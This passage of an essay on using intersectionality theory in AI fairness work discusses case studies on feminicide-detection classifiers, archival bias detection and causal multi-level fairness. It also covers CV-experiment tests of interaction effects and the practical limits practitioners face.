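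A team designing a loan application might use figuration to notice that its form is built for people with one employer and a monthly salary. It could then use critical fabulation to write a story about a cleaner with five employers filling in the form. She would get stuck on the first page, so the team would find the problem before collecting any data.

The theory changed what participants talked about. According to Turcios and colleagues, the workshops encouraged them to consider how a system might affect people unlike themselves. The paper describes no algorithm, so three of the criteria about mathematics didn't apply. It discusses the method and the tensions that arise when people from different disciplines try to use it. Testing whether the concepts lead to better designs would require a second group that spent the same hours on ordinary design exercises, and judges who didn't know which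 group produced each design.

### Helping activists count killings

Activists who record feminicides do much of their work by reading the news, since official figures are often missing or hard to obtain. They have little time or money, and reading about murdered women day after day is distressing. Data Against Feminicide, an international project run by researchers and activists, developed software to reduce how much these activists have to read. A classifier picks out news stories that probably describe a feminicide, the system alerts the activists, and they decide which cases to record.

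The project drew on three years of participatory work and interviews with 41 activists and groups in 18 countries, according to Queen Mary University of London's *Data activism against feminicide*. In *News as Data for Activists*, Bhargava and colleagues reported that 26 groups were using the alerts by 2022. They found that the system worked less well for groups with a more specific focus, such as violence against women of a particular race.

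As with the airport scanners, a good overall figure can hide this kind of failure. If 5 of every 100 relevant articles describe killings by police, a classifier that misses all 5 can still find 95% of the relevant articles, but it would be useless to a group that monitors police violence.

In *Towards Intersectional Feminist and Participatory ML* (2022), Suresh, Movva and colleagues set out to build models focused on intersectional identities instead of the statistical majority. Their partners included the Sovereign Bodies Institute, which documents violence against Indigenous people, and the African American Policy Forum, which Crenshaw co-founded and which campaigns over police killings of Black women.

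Suresh's MIT doctoral thesis, *Context and Participation in Machine Learning* (2023), explains how the team collected training data. They took positive examples from sources such as articles about cases already in an organisation's database. For negative examples, they looked for near misses, meaning irrelevant articles that a model could easily confuse with relevant ones. For a group that monitors police killings of Black women, a near miss might be a report that police had shot a Black man. The team then repeated the process, adding examples where the model was weak.

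Labelling also made the team and its partners discuss who counts as a victim of feminicide. Every training article needs a yes-or-no label, so someone has to decide, for example, how to label an article about the killing of a trans woman whom the newspaper describes as a man. Organisations that had been making such decisions for years took part in the discussion, whereas in an ordinary project a developer might settle the question with a line of instructions to crowd workers.

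The project drew on the theory mainly through *Data Feminism*. The thesis organises its approach under four of the book's principles: challenge power, embrace pluralism, consider context, and rethink binaries and hierarchies. Klein and D'Ignazio (2024) credit both Collins and the Combahee River Collective, a Black feminist group of the 1970s. Applying the four principles did not require sorting the problem into Collins's levels or domains.

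Some of the team's choices needed no theory, such as training a model on examples from the client's own files, which any competent developer would do. The theory made more difference to the choice of client. Suresh and colleagues started with people who were already challenging the state's failure to count these deaths and asked what software would help them, whereas most of the fairness research they were reacting to starts with an existing system and tries to correct it.

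Suresh and colleagues evaluated the models using measurements, a reading of the results and the partners' own judgments. They concentrated on whether the models found articles relevant to each group, which was the right test of the classifiers. Activists would also want to compare the hours spent reading and the cases missed in a month with the alerts and a month without them. The number of groups using the system suggests that they found it useful, but it doesn't measure how much time the system saved or whether it overlooked particular victims. The researchers also acknowledge that no technology can resolve inequalities this deep.

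Northeastern University's *Counterdata Network* describes later versions of the project that group stories about the same event, along with experiments in summarising articles and extracting data from them. The research team has also been designing tools with five Brazilian human rights organisations since 2023, according to Ars Electronica, an Austrian arts and technology organisation that gave the project an honorary mention.

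The newest trial, from 2026, grew out of this work. Activists who had helped design the earlier tools wanted to know whether AI could also improve how the media report feminicide, and Gao and colleagues began by running labelling workshops. Participants worked together to label a set of news articles in several languages. One of the six researchers had been monitoring feminicide in Uruguay for more than ten years, so the line between researcher and community was less clear than in most AI projects. The dataset is the first step towards possible tools for journalists, and a fair trial of those tools would compare articles written with and without them.

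### Looking for bias in an archive

For *Investigating the Capabilities and Limitations of Machine Learning for Identifying Bias* (2025), Havens, Terras and colleagues worked with the University of Edinburgh's archive. Archivists there and elsewhere have begun to review old catalogue descriptions for biased language, but doing this by hand is slow. The researchers trained classifiers to find descriptions that might show gender bias, and asked the archive's staff what they thought of the results.

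The bias is often hard to spot. According to one entry, Susan Binnie Anderson, a doctor who married and had two children, twice tried to return to medicine full-time "but this just wasn't to be". No word in the entry is offensive, yet a reader may conclude that marriage and motherhood naturally end a woman's career. The entry doesn't discuss whether employers or social expectations stood in her way.

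Five people had labelled 11,888 descriptions for two kinds of gender bias (stereotypes and omissions) and for gendered words, names and occupations. They often disagreed. When Havens and colleagues compared each labeller's decisions on the two kinds of bias with the others', the average F1 score was only 0.43. The best classifier scored 0.76 against the combined labels, so it had learned to imitate the group's overall judgment fairly well, but that doesn't mean the group was right. The classifier also missed about 43% of the descriptions that the labellers had marked as omissions.

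Theory affected the project in two main ways. Most work on biased data aims to remove the bias, whereas Havens and colleagues wanted to make it visible, because deleting prejudiced language from an archive also deletes evidence of prejudice. They also trained simple models from scratch instead of adapting a large language model. With a large model, they could not have told whether a judgment came from the archive's labels or from the text the model was originally trained on.

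Collins's four domains had a smaller role. Havens had earlier proposed using them to analyse catalogue descriptions, and the paper gives a museum as its example of the hegemonic domain, where archives presumably belong too. The paper uses feminist theory to interpret the staff's comments but doesn't sort them into the domains. Havens and colleagues also limited the classifiers to gender bias because social biases are so complicated, but this left a project inspired by intersectionality with a single-axis tool.

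### What the archivists noticed

Ten members of staff attended a two-hour workshop, after a pilot with four other researchers. They found a fault in the labels that no accuracy score would have revealed. A participant asked why "housekeeping", mentioned in one description as a woman's interest, had no occupation label. The labellers had reserved that label for job titles, which many women in the archive had never had the chance to hold, so a scheme for detecting gender bias had reproduced some of that bias.

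Participants also worried that the labels might lead someone to remove gendered words and lose information. Sometimes "Mrs" and a surname are all a record contains about a woman. One participant had used such a title, along with the fuller records on the husband, to identify a woman in a painting. The participant then learned that her money had helped the couple build their art collection. A programmer who replaced gendered titles with neutral ones would have removed that clue.

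The hardest question was whose words to use. One catalogue entry described a person as a "Highland traveler", the person's own term, which many people now consider derogatory. A present-day member of the community had asked the archive to use "Gypsy Roma Traveler" instead. The participants agreed that it was best to include both the old and new terms and explain the context, though they disliked how clumsy this could make the descriptions. Collins proposed settling such differences through dialogue, but the person described in the entry could no longer take part.

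Several comments were more about the institution than the language. Participants wanted to know who sat on the boards that set cataloguing standards. One said they needed to do roughly a doctorate's worth of research to establish a woman's role in a collection, but had only six months to catalogue the whole collection. Another thought the classifiers' results could support requests for more staff. This might be the classifiers' most practical use, although it wouldn't require them to be very accurate.

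Havens and colleagues repeatedly told participants that nobody was blaming them for biased descriptions. Some still found the discussion "intimidating" and "self-revealing". Agre had described the same reaction to structural criticism. This discomfort may have affected the findings, because people who feel exposed are less likely to say what they think.

The workshop is good evidence of what ten people at one institution thought. It can't show whether the classifiers make cataloguing better or faster, because the participants discussed printed examples and charts and did not use the software in their work. They also disagreed about the large number of stereotypes and omissions the classifiers had found in a collection of photographic slides. One suspected a problem with the data, while another wasn't surprised, because the images dated from the height of the British Empire.

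A participant sensibly suggested testing this by running the classifiers on collections the staff already know well, to see whether the classifiers detect the biases the staff know are there. To compare the classifiers with ordinary practice, the archive could give two groups of cataloguers the same descriptions, show the classifiers' labels to only one group, and record how long each group takes and what it misses.

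## Is the framework too hard to use in engineering work?

Like the Edinburgh archivist with six months to catalogue a whole collection, an engineer with a launch date could complain that Collins's framework demands more research than the job allows. "Too hard to use" can mean several things. The framework might give engineers nothing to compute, or no way to know when they have looked far enough. Every mathematical model of people might fail its standards. Engineers might lack the time, training or authority to apply it. Finally, the framework might assume the domination it is meant to reveal, in which case more time and training would only make engineers more confident in their mistakes.

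### Something to compute

Costanza-Chock's essay contains questions but no formulas. In *Causal Multi-Level Fairness*, Mhasawade and Chunara (2020) give formulas for the relation between a person and a neighbourhood, drawing on sociology but not on Collins. They argue that fairness researchers treat race as a fixed property of an individual and so miss larger-scale causes. For example, they cite evidence that sepsis patients from poor neighbourhoods are more likely to return to hospital than patients from richer ones with the same individual risk factors.

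Suppose an insurer predicts people's health risk and charges them more if their predicted risk is higher. A causal diagram represents the factors that affect health risk as variables, with arrows from causes to their effects. The neighbourhood variables are socioeconomic status (A_P) and services (P), and the individual variables are experience of racial discrimination (A_I) and body-mass index (I). The outcome, health risk, is Y. A poor neighbourhood can raise someone's risk by four routes.

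| Route | In symbols | Unfair? |
|---|---|---|
| The neighbourhood has few health services | A_P → P → Y | No |
| The neighbourhood raises body-mass index | A_P → I → Y | Yes |
| The neighbourhood exposes people to discrimination, which harms health directly | A_P → A_I → Y | No |
| The neighbourhood exposes people to discrimination, which raises body-mass index | A_P → A_I → I → Y | Yes |

The last column assumes that only routes through I are unfair, as Mhasawade and Chunara do to illustrate the calculation. Many people would also call the direct harm from discrimination unfair. The mathematics works with either assumption, so someone has to choose. Mhasawade and Chunara suggest that policymakers, lawyers and computer scientists might discuss the choice, but their list leaves out the people who live in the neighbourhood.

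By their definition, a decision is fair if the person would have received the same one in a world where they had the advantaged position at both levels. A developer who counts only some routes as unfair changes only those. If all the effects are linear, the unfair part of a prediction is:

unfair effect = c × (a + b)

Here a is the effect of discrimination on body-mass index, b is the effect of the neighbourhood on it, and c is the effect of each point of body-mass index on the risk score. Suppose discrimination adds 1 point to someone's body-mass index, the neighbourhood adds 2, and each point adds 3 to the score. The unfair effect is 3 × (1 + 2) = 9, so a score of 60 for a person with both disadvantages would be corrected to 51. A developer who corrected only for discrimination would subtract 3 and leave the neighbourhood's 6 points in place. The correction has to depend on each person's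 circumstances, because subtracting 9 from everyone would not change the gaps between people.

This answers the complaint that larger-scale causes give engineers nothing to compute. But the computation isn't enough, because its effect on people depends on who is using it, and the formula doesn't include that. Mhasawade and Chunara mention algorithms that allocate health services to people predicted to smoke. Subtracting the neighbourhood's effect from those predictions would lower the scores of people in poor neighbourhoods, who might then get less help. If an insurer made the same subtraction, they would get a discount.

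Mhasawade and Chunara first tested the method in ten simulations of 2,000 people each. They compared predictions for the original simulated data with predictions for a version in which everyone's disadvantages were switched. Correcting only at the individual level left a large average difference, between 0.7 and 0.9, and so did treating the neighbourhood as another individual attribute. Correcting at both levels brought the difference close to zero and reduced accuracy from 94.5% to 91.5%. These results show only that the method works if its assumptions are true, because the simulated data obeyed the same equations as the correction.

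Their second test used US census records on 48,842 people to predict who earned more than $50,000. Accuracy was 78.87% after correcting for sex alone, and 77.92% after also correcting for marital status and nationality. Nationality represented the larger-scale cause. This was an awkward choice, as Mhasawade and Chunara half concede when they say other datasets might better show the need for their method. They also followed earlier studies in leaving out race, so the only test on real data omits the attribute that motivates most of the paper.

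The method requires a complete and correct diagram, which nobody has for a real city. The diagram also can't contain loops, so Mhasawade and Chunara exclude a neighbourhood's average income as a cause, since one resident's pay rise increases it. Their main example comes close to breaking this rule, because researchers usually calculate a neighbourhood's socioeconomic status from its residents' incomes, schooling and jobs.

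Excluding loops removes much of Collins's theory. Collins wrote in 2017 that domination and resistance continually shape each other. Residents who successfully campaign for a clinic change the services that affect their health, but the diagram has no arrow for this. The diagram also omits community in Collins's sense, because it represents the neighbourhood as a level of wealth and not as people who interpret what happens to them.

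### Testing whether the effects combine

Mathematics can also help with a more basic claim of the theory, that the joint effect of racism and sexism differs from the sum of their separate effects. Social scientists have complained that they can't draw testable predictions from writing on intersectionality. In *Causally Interpreting Intersectionality Theory*, Bright, Malinsky and Thompson (2016) reply that some typical claims of intersectionality theory are about cause and effect, and that researchers can represent these in a causal diagram and test them.

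In a hypothetical experiment, researchers send employers 2,000 equally good CVs and assign the names at random, so that 500 CVs suggest each of the four combinations of race and sex.

| Name suggests | CVs sent | Interviews offered | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White man | 500 | 150 | 30% |
| White woman | 500 | 125 | 25% |
| Black man | 500 | 120 | 24% |
| Black woman | 500 | 70 | 14% |

Compared with a white man's name, a white woman's name lowers the rate by 5 percentage points and a Black man's name lowers it by 6. If these effects added up, a Black woman's name would lower it by 11 points, to 19%. The actual rate is 14%, so the interaction is −5 points. Because the names were assigned at random, these effects come from the names and not from any difference in qualifications.

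The result could still be due to chance. With 500 CVs in each group, the 95% range for the interaction runs from about −12 to +2 points, which includes zero. The researchers would need about 2,200 CVs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point interaction. Few people could send 8,800 job applications to human employers, but a developer can run that many through a hiring tool in a day. This makes AI systems unusually well suited to testing this part of the theory.

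The test depends on a choice of scale, which researchers should make before they see the results. Suppose the rates were 40% for white men, 20% for white women, 20% for Black men and 10% for Black women. Subtracting both 20-point gaps from 40% predicts 0% for Black women, so they do better than expected. But each disadvantage also halves the rate, and halving 40% twice gives 10%, so there is no interaction on this scale. Black women have the worst chances whichever scale is used, so a developer who correctly reported "no intersectional effect" on the second scale could still mislead readers about the harm.

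Some people also dispute that race and sex can be causes, since nobody can assign them at random. Bright and colleagues argue that belonging to a demographic category can have causal effects. The CV experiment avoids most of this dispute because it changes only what an employer perceives. For the same reason, it doesn't measure how racism may have affected an applicant's schooling.

Collins lists among the common principles of intersectionality that systems of oppression "mutually construct one another", which is a stronger claim than an interaction could establish. An interaction of −5 points shows that the effects of two systems combine at one stage of hiring. To find out whether employers' racism came to depend on ideas about gender, researchers would need historical evidence from company records, laws and testimony as well as CVs.

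### When to stop looking

Even a team that can compute all this has to decide what to leave out. If it lists five systems of oppression, there are 26 ways to combine two or more of them. Examining every combination at all three levels would take 78 inquiries, more than most teams could finish before a launch.

Collins argues that some systems of oppression matter more than others in a particular setting, and she wants researchers to analyse which ones do. She doesn't ask them to give every system equal attention, so a team reviewing visa software could reasonably start with nationality, race and religion and leave age until later.

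Focusing on what seems salient makes the work manageable, but it isn't a safe rule for deciding when to stop looking for other forms of oppression. In Collins's example, gender and sexuality had long shaped US policy but became salient only in response to the feminist movement. Before then, a team that looked only at what seemed salient would have missed sexism. The groups such a team overlooks today are likely to be those that haven't yet organised or that nobody has counted.

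*Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (2026) describes a more systematic way to choose. The method identifies points in an organisation's workflow where unfairness could arise, and practitioners judge how realistic each hazard is. In two case studies, practitioners judged that some plausible hazards were less important, arose only under certain conditions, or were already partly under control. One participant realised that colleagues had been taking many useful precautions without knowing it.

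Practitioners know things about their workplace that outsiders would not guess, so it is sensible to filter hazards by their judgments. But they also have an interest in finding that things are under control, and they judged hazards partly by whether the hazards fell within the workflow the analysts had modelled. An investor's deadline or a national law usually lies outside such a model, so this filter could remove institutional harms before anyone examines them.

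The complaint about thresholds also applies to fairness formulas. Under the four-fifths rule, a selection rate that is 79% of the highest group's rate fails and one that is 81% passes, but only because regulators chose 80% as the cutoff. The definition of demographic parity doesn't specify how large a gap is too large. Collins's framework is at a disadvantage in one respect, because there is no agreed convention for lost dignity or broken conversations as there is for selection rates.

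A team can decide when to stop analysing by asking whether an answer would change what it does. This rule comes from ordinary decision-making, not from Collins. Suppose the team has two weeks left and two open questions about a hiring tool. If the tool rejects older women too often, the team will retrain it. If the client is using the tool to replace experienced recruiters, the team can do nothing, because the contract is signed. The team should spend the two weeks on the first question. The second seems pointless only because the team can't act on the answer, so it should send the question to someone who can and record what evidence would make it return to the question.

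### Fitting people into equations

A more radical objection is that the theory rules out engineering work altogether. Under two of Turcios and colleagues' criteria, researchers should avoid "rigidly encapsulating individuals to fit into mathematical equations" and should not dilute people's identities for computational convenience. Every classifier represents people as numbers, and nearly every row in a dataset leaves out most of a person's life. If that violates the criteria, an engineer can satisfy them only by not building a model.

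Turcios and colleagues probably don't mean this. The guideline that contains these criteria also calls for intersectional variables in a project's analysis, and another calls for new features that capture how social categories interact. Both assume that there will be a model. On this milder reading, which rests on the word "rigidly", engineers may simplify, but they should be able to justify each simplification on grounds other than their own convenience.

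An engineer can act on the milder reading. Suppose a lender's model rejected 12 of the 40 applicants who chose "other" for their race. Moving the 40 into named racial categories, the step that Turcios and colleagues criticised in the census project, would overrule their answers. Dropping them would hide how the model treats them. The engineer can instead keep the group and report the rejection rate as 30%, with a range of about 18% to 45%. The range is too wide to prove much, but it honestly reflects what the lender knows. If the lender needs a better answer, it can collect more data or ask those applicants how they would describe themselves.

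Neither Turcios and colleagues nor Collins says how much simplification is acceptable, so reviewers can disagree about whether a project has gone too far. A criterion that every model failed would not help them choose between a carefully built model and a careless one. Reviewers could more usefully score projects by how they handled people who didn't fit the categories, and publish examples of good and bad practice.

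Ovalle and colleagues, who would keep subgroup metrics, take a more permissive position. They write that intersectionality gives fairness researchers more practical approaches and doesn't remove anyone from the field. They add that the questions they used to review papers are not a checklist for deciding who has "truly" engaged with the theory. All but one of them trained mainly as computer scientists, and they wrote their recommendations for people with similar training.

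A team that widens its analysis beyond subgroup metrics and studies why some divorced women have shorter credit histories may conclude that a lender should stop using credit history, or that no adjustment to its model will help. Structural engineers also sometimes advise a client not to build on a site, so reaching such conclusions can be part of engineering, even if an engineer may feel that it isn't. The theory would be incompatible with engineering only if it always led to advice against building, and neither group of researchers says that it does.

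### Time, training and authority

Whatever the theory permits, someone has to apply the framework during ordinary working hours. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest body of evidence about this. It reviews 161 studies of people who build AI in companies, published between 2019 and August 2025.

Before 2022, many practitioners had never heard of fairness toolkits, which are software packages that calculate measures like those in the fairness formulas. Since 2023, more studies have found practitioners using these toolkits and adapting them to their own products. Data scientists and product managers who once rarely used fairness checklists have also begun to rewrite the items and build them into their normal routines. This is encouraging for Collins's framework, because a checklist could include a question about who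 can appeal a decision as easily as one about error rates.

However, practitioners can adopt these methods without understanding them. More than 120 of the studies found that practitioners, including some whose job it was, lacked the expertise or training to do this work well. Interviewees often didn't know how disparate impact, which compares selection rates, differed from equal opportunity, which compares how often qualified people are selected. In one study, many participants ran every metric in a toolkit without knowing what each one meant, then picked some to argue that the model was fair. Others tried to remove bias by deleting the column for sex, although a model can often infer sex from the remaining columns.

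These mistakes weaken the usual form of the objection, which contrasts a difficult theory with easy formulas, because practitioners get the formulas wrong too. But the mistakes also suggest that if a company added Collins's framework to its toolkit without training anyone, a team could fill in boxes marked "personal", "community" and "institutional" in an hour and present the result as proof that it had considered power.

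Deng and colleagues had to rely mostly on people's accounts of their own work. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the studies, and only two studies ran controlled experiments. Only nine studies included participants from Asia. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft, which developed one of the toolkits. The rise in reported use is probably real, since it appears in many separate studies, but the review can't show whether the toolkits made products fairer.

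A smaller study found much the same obstacles. Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025), in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, interviewed 26 practitioners about AI projects in 23 countries. Some at first confused fairness with accuracy. The practitioners' teams often put fairness behind model performance, deadlines and missing features. Boufaied and colleagues also note that developers can receive vague requirements, such as that a loan system must treat applicants "fairly regardless of their financial background". A developer can't test whether a system meets that requirement, and a lender could hardly follow it, since part of a lender's job is to assess applicants' finances.

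Training would help with confusion, but it wouldn't extend deadlines. One study in Deng and colleagues' review found that organisations had told practitioners to respond to public scandals instead of actively looking for harmful bias. When companies consult users, they usually do so after the main features are final. By then, a community that objects to the whole product can influence only its details, as happened to Amsterdam's Participation Council.

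Lack of authority also wears people down. *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) reports emotional and moral fatigue among practitioners who keep raising fairness in organisations that reward speed, and warns that they may withdraw, find excuses for the organisation or give in. It also cautions companies against relying on staff from underrepresented groups to speak for everyone like them. A manager trying to follow Collins could easily make this mistake by asking the only Black woman on a team to handle the questions about Black women. The paper recommends dedicated resources and responsibility shared across roles.

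Collins's theory helps explain why an engineer has so little authority, but it is less specific about who ought to act. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young addressed that question with a theory of structural injustice, meaning harm that arises when many people follow accepted rules and none of them intends it. The political theorist Maeve McKeown later classed such injustice as pure if nobody involved has the power to change the structure, avoidable if powerful agents could change it but fail to, and deliberate if they keep it going for their own gain. Her example of avoidable injustice is homelessness in rich states, which have the means to end it. Her example of deliberate injustice is multinational companies lobbying governments to keep garment workers' wages low.

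*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) applies this theory to benchmarks, the standard tests that companies use to compare AI models. A researcher who builds a system for a language with few speakers may do excellent work and still get little recognition, because the best-known tests for language models mostly use English. Other researchers chase high scores because journals, customers and funders notice them. Although no single person created this arrangement, Branford and Kraft call it avoidable rather than pure structural injustice, because its harms are now foreseeable and the most influential laboratories could change it. They therefore assign these laboratories a greater share of the responsibility.

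Their argument depends on how much one laboratory can change. A company that stopped reporting a popular English test might lose customers to competitors that still reported it. Branford and Kraft accept that collective action is necessary and that the whole field bears some responsibility. A laboratory could do more by adding tests than by dropping them. If it published results for 50 neglected languages with every new model, competitors would have a reason to do the same, and the laboratory could keep reporting its English results.

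The same reasoning gives a fairer answer to the engineer who has no time. Suppose a company's hiring tool rejects qualified disabled applicants and an engineer notices two weeks before launch. The engineer can document the problem and report it. An executive who can postpone the launch has more power and so a greater duty to act. If the company knows about the harm and lobbies against audits to protect its sales, McKeown would call the injustice deliberate. Young and McKeown thus offer a way to match each finding with a person who ought to respond, which the three levels lack. Their theory can't ensure that the person responds, and it explains less than Collins's framework does about why disabled women and disabled men may face different obstacles.

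### Finding what it assumes

The last objection would remain even if engineers had ample time and advanced training in sociology. Collins starts from the view that systems of oppression interlock. An analyst who looks for domination at three levels will probably find something to report at each, so the result may reflect the method more than the AI system.

Some of Collins's statements are open to this criticism. She says that resistance is always present, even when it seems invisible. No observation could count against that, because an analyst who found no resistance could conclude that it was hidden. She also treats intersecting oppressions as universal, though their forms vary from place to place.

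Collins called the four domains a heuristic, which suggests where to look without predicting what anyone will find. A doctor who asks every patient about chest pain isn't claiming that every patient has heart disease. Turcios and colleagues quote her similar advice to treat definitions of intersectionality as "starting points for investigations rather than end points of analysis". A heuristic can't be true or false, but it can waste time, so the right test is whether teams that use the four domains find more real problems for the same effort than teams that don't.

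A claim about a particular system is a hypothesis that can turn out to be false. Practitioners set aside some hazards in *Fairness Hazard Analysis*, which shows that a search for unfairness can give a negative answer. The table gives four example claims that a three-level analysis might produce, with a result that would count against each.

| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| An airport scanner flags transgender travellers far more often than others | Volunteers pass through several scanners, and the alarm rates are about equal |
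| A platform wrongly removes more posts in African American English | Speakers of the dialect label a random sample of posts, and the error rates match those for other posts |
| A funder's payment rule leads a training scheme to turn parents away | Similar schemes with a different payment rule turn away just as many |
| A hiring tool penalises Black women by more than the sum of its penalties for race and sex | A large CV experiment finds an interaction close to zero on the scale that the researchers chose beforehand |

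Analysts can still mislead themselves by testing many claims and keeping only those that succeed. If a team tests 20 subgroups that a system treats identically, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm for each, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm when the tests are independent. Collins's framework makes this problem worse by suggesting more groups to test. Analysts can address it by treating the first result as a lead and checking it on new data. Smart Check's bias changed direction between its first version and the live pilot, so it would have been wrong to report the first result as a lasting property of the model.

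Some scholars would reject this way of testing the theory. Turcios and colleagues cite Ange-Marie Hancock's view that intersectionality is a critical theory, which aims to expose and change injustice, and that it doesn't fit a model of research built on validation. That is a reasonable defence of a moral commitment, since nobody needs an experiment to justify opposing racism, but a factual claim about a scanner still needs testing, because a company that rebuilds the wrong part of a machine helps no one. If the alarm rates turn out to be equal, the analysts should drop the claim about the scanner, even if they still have good evidence that officers treat transgender travellers badly during the search.
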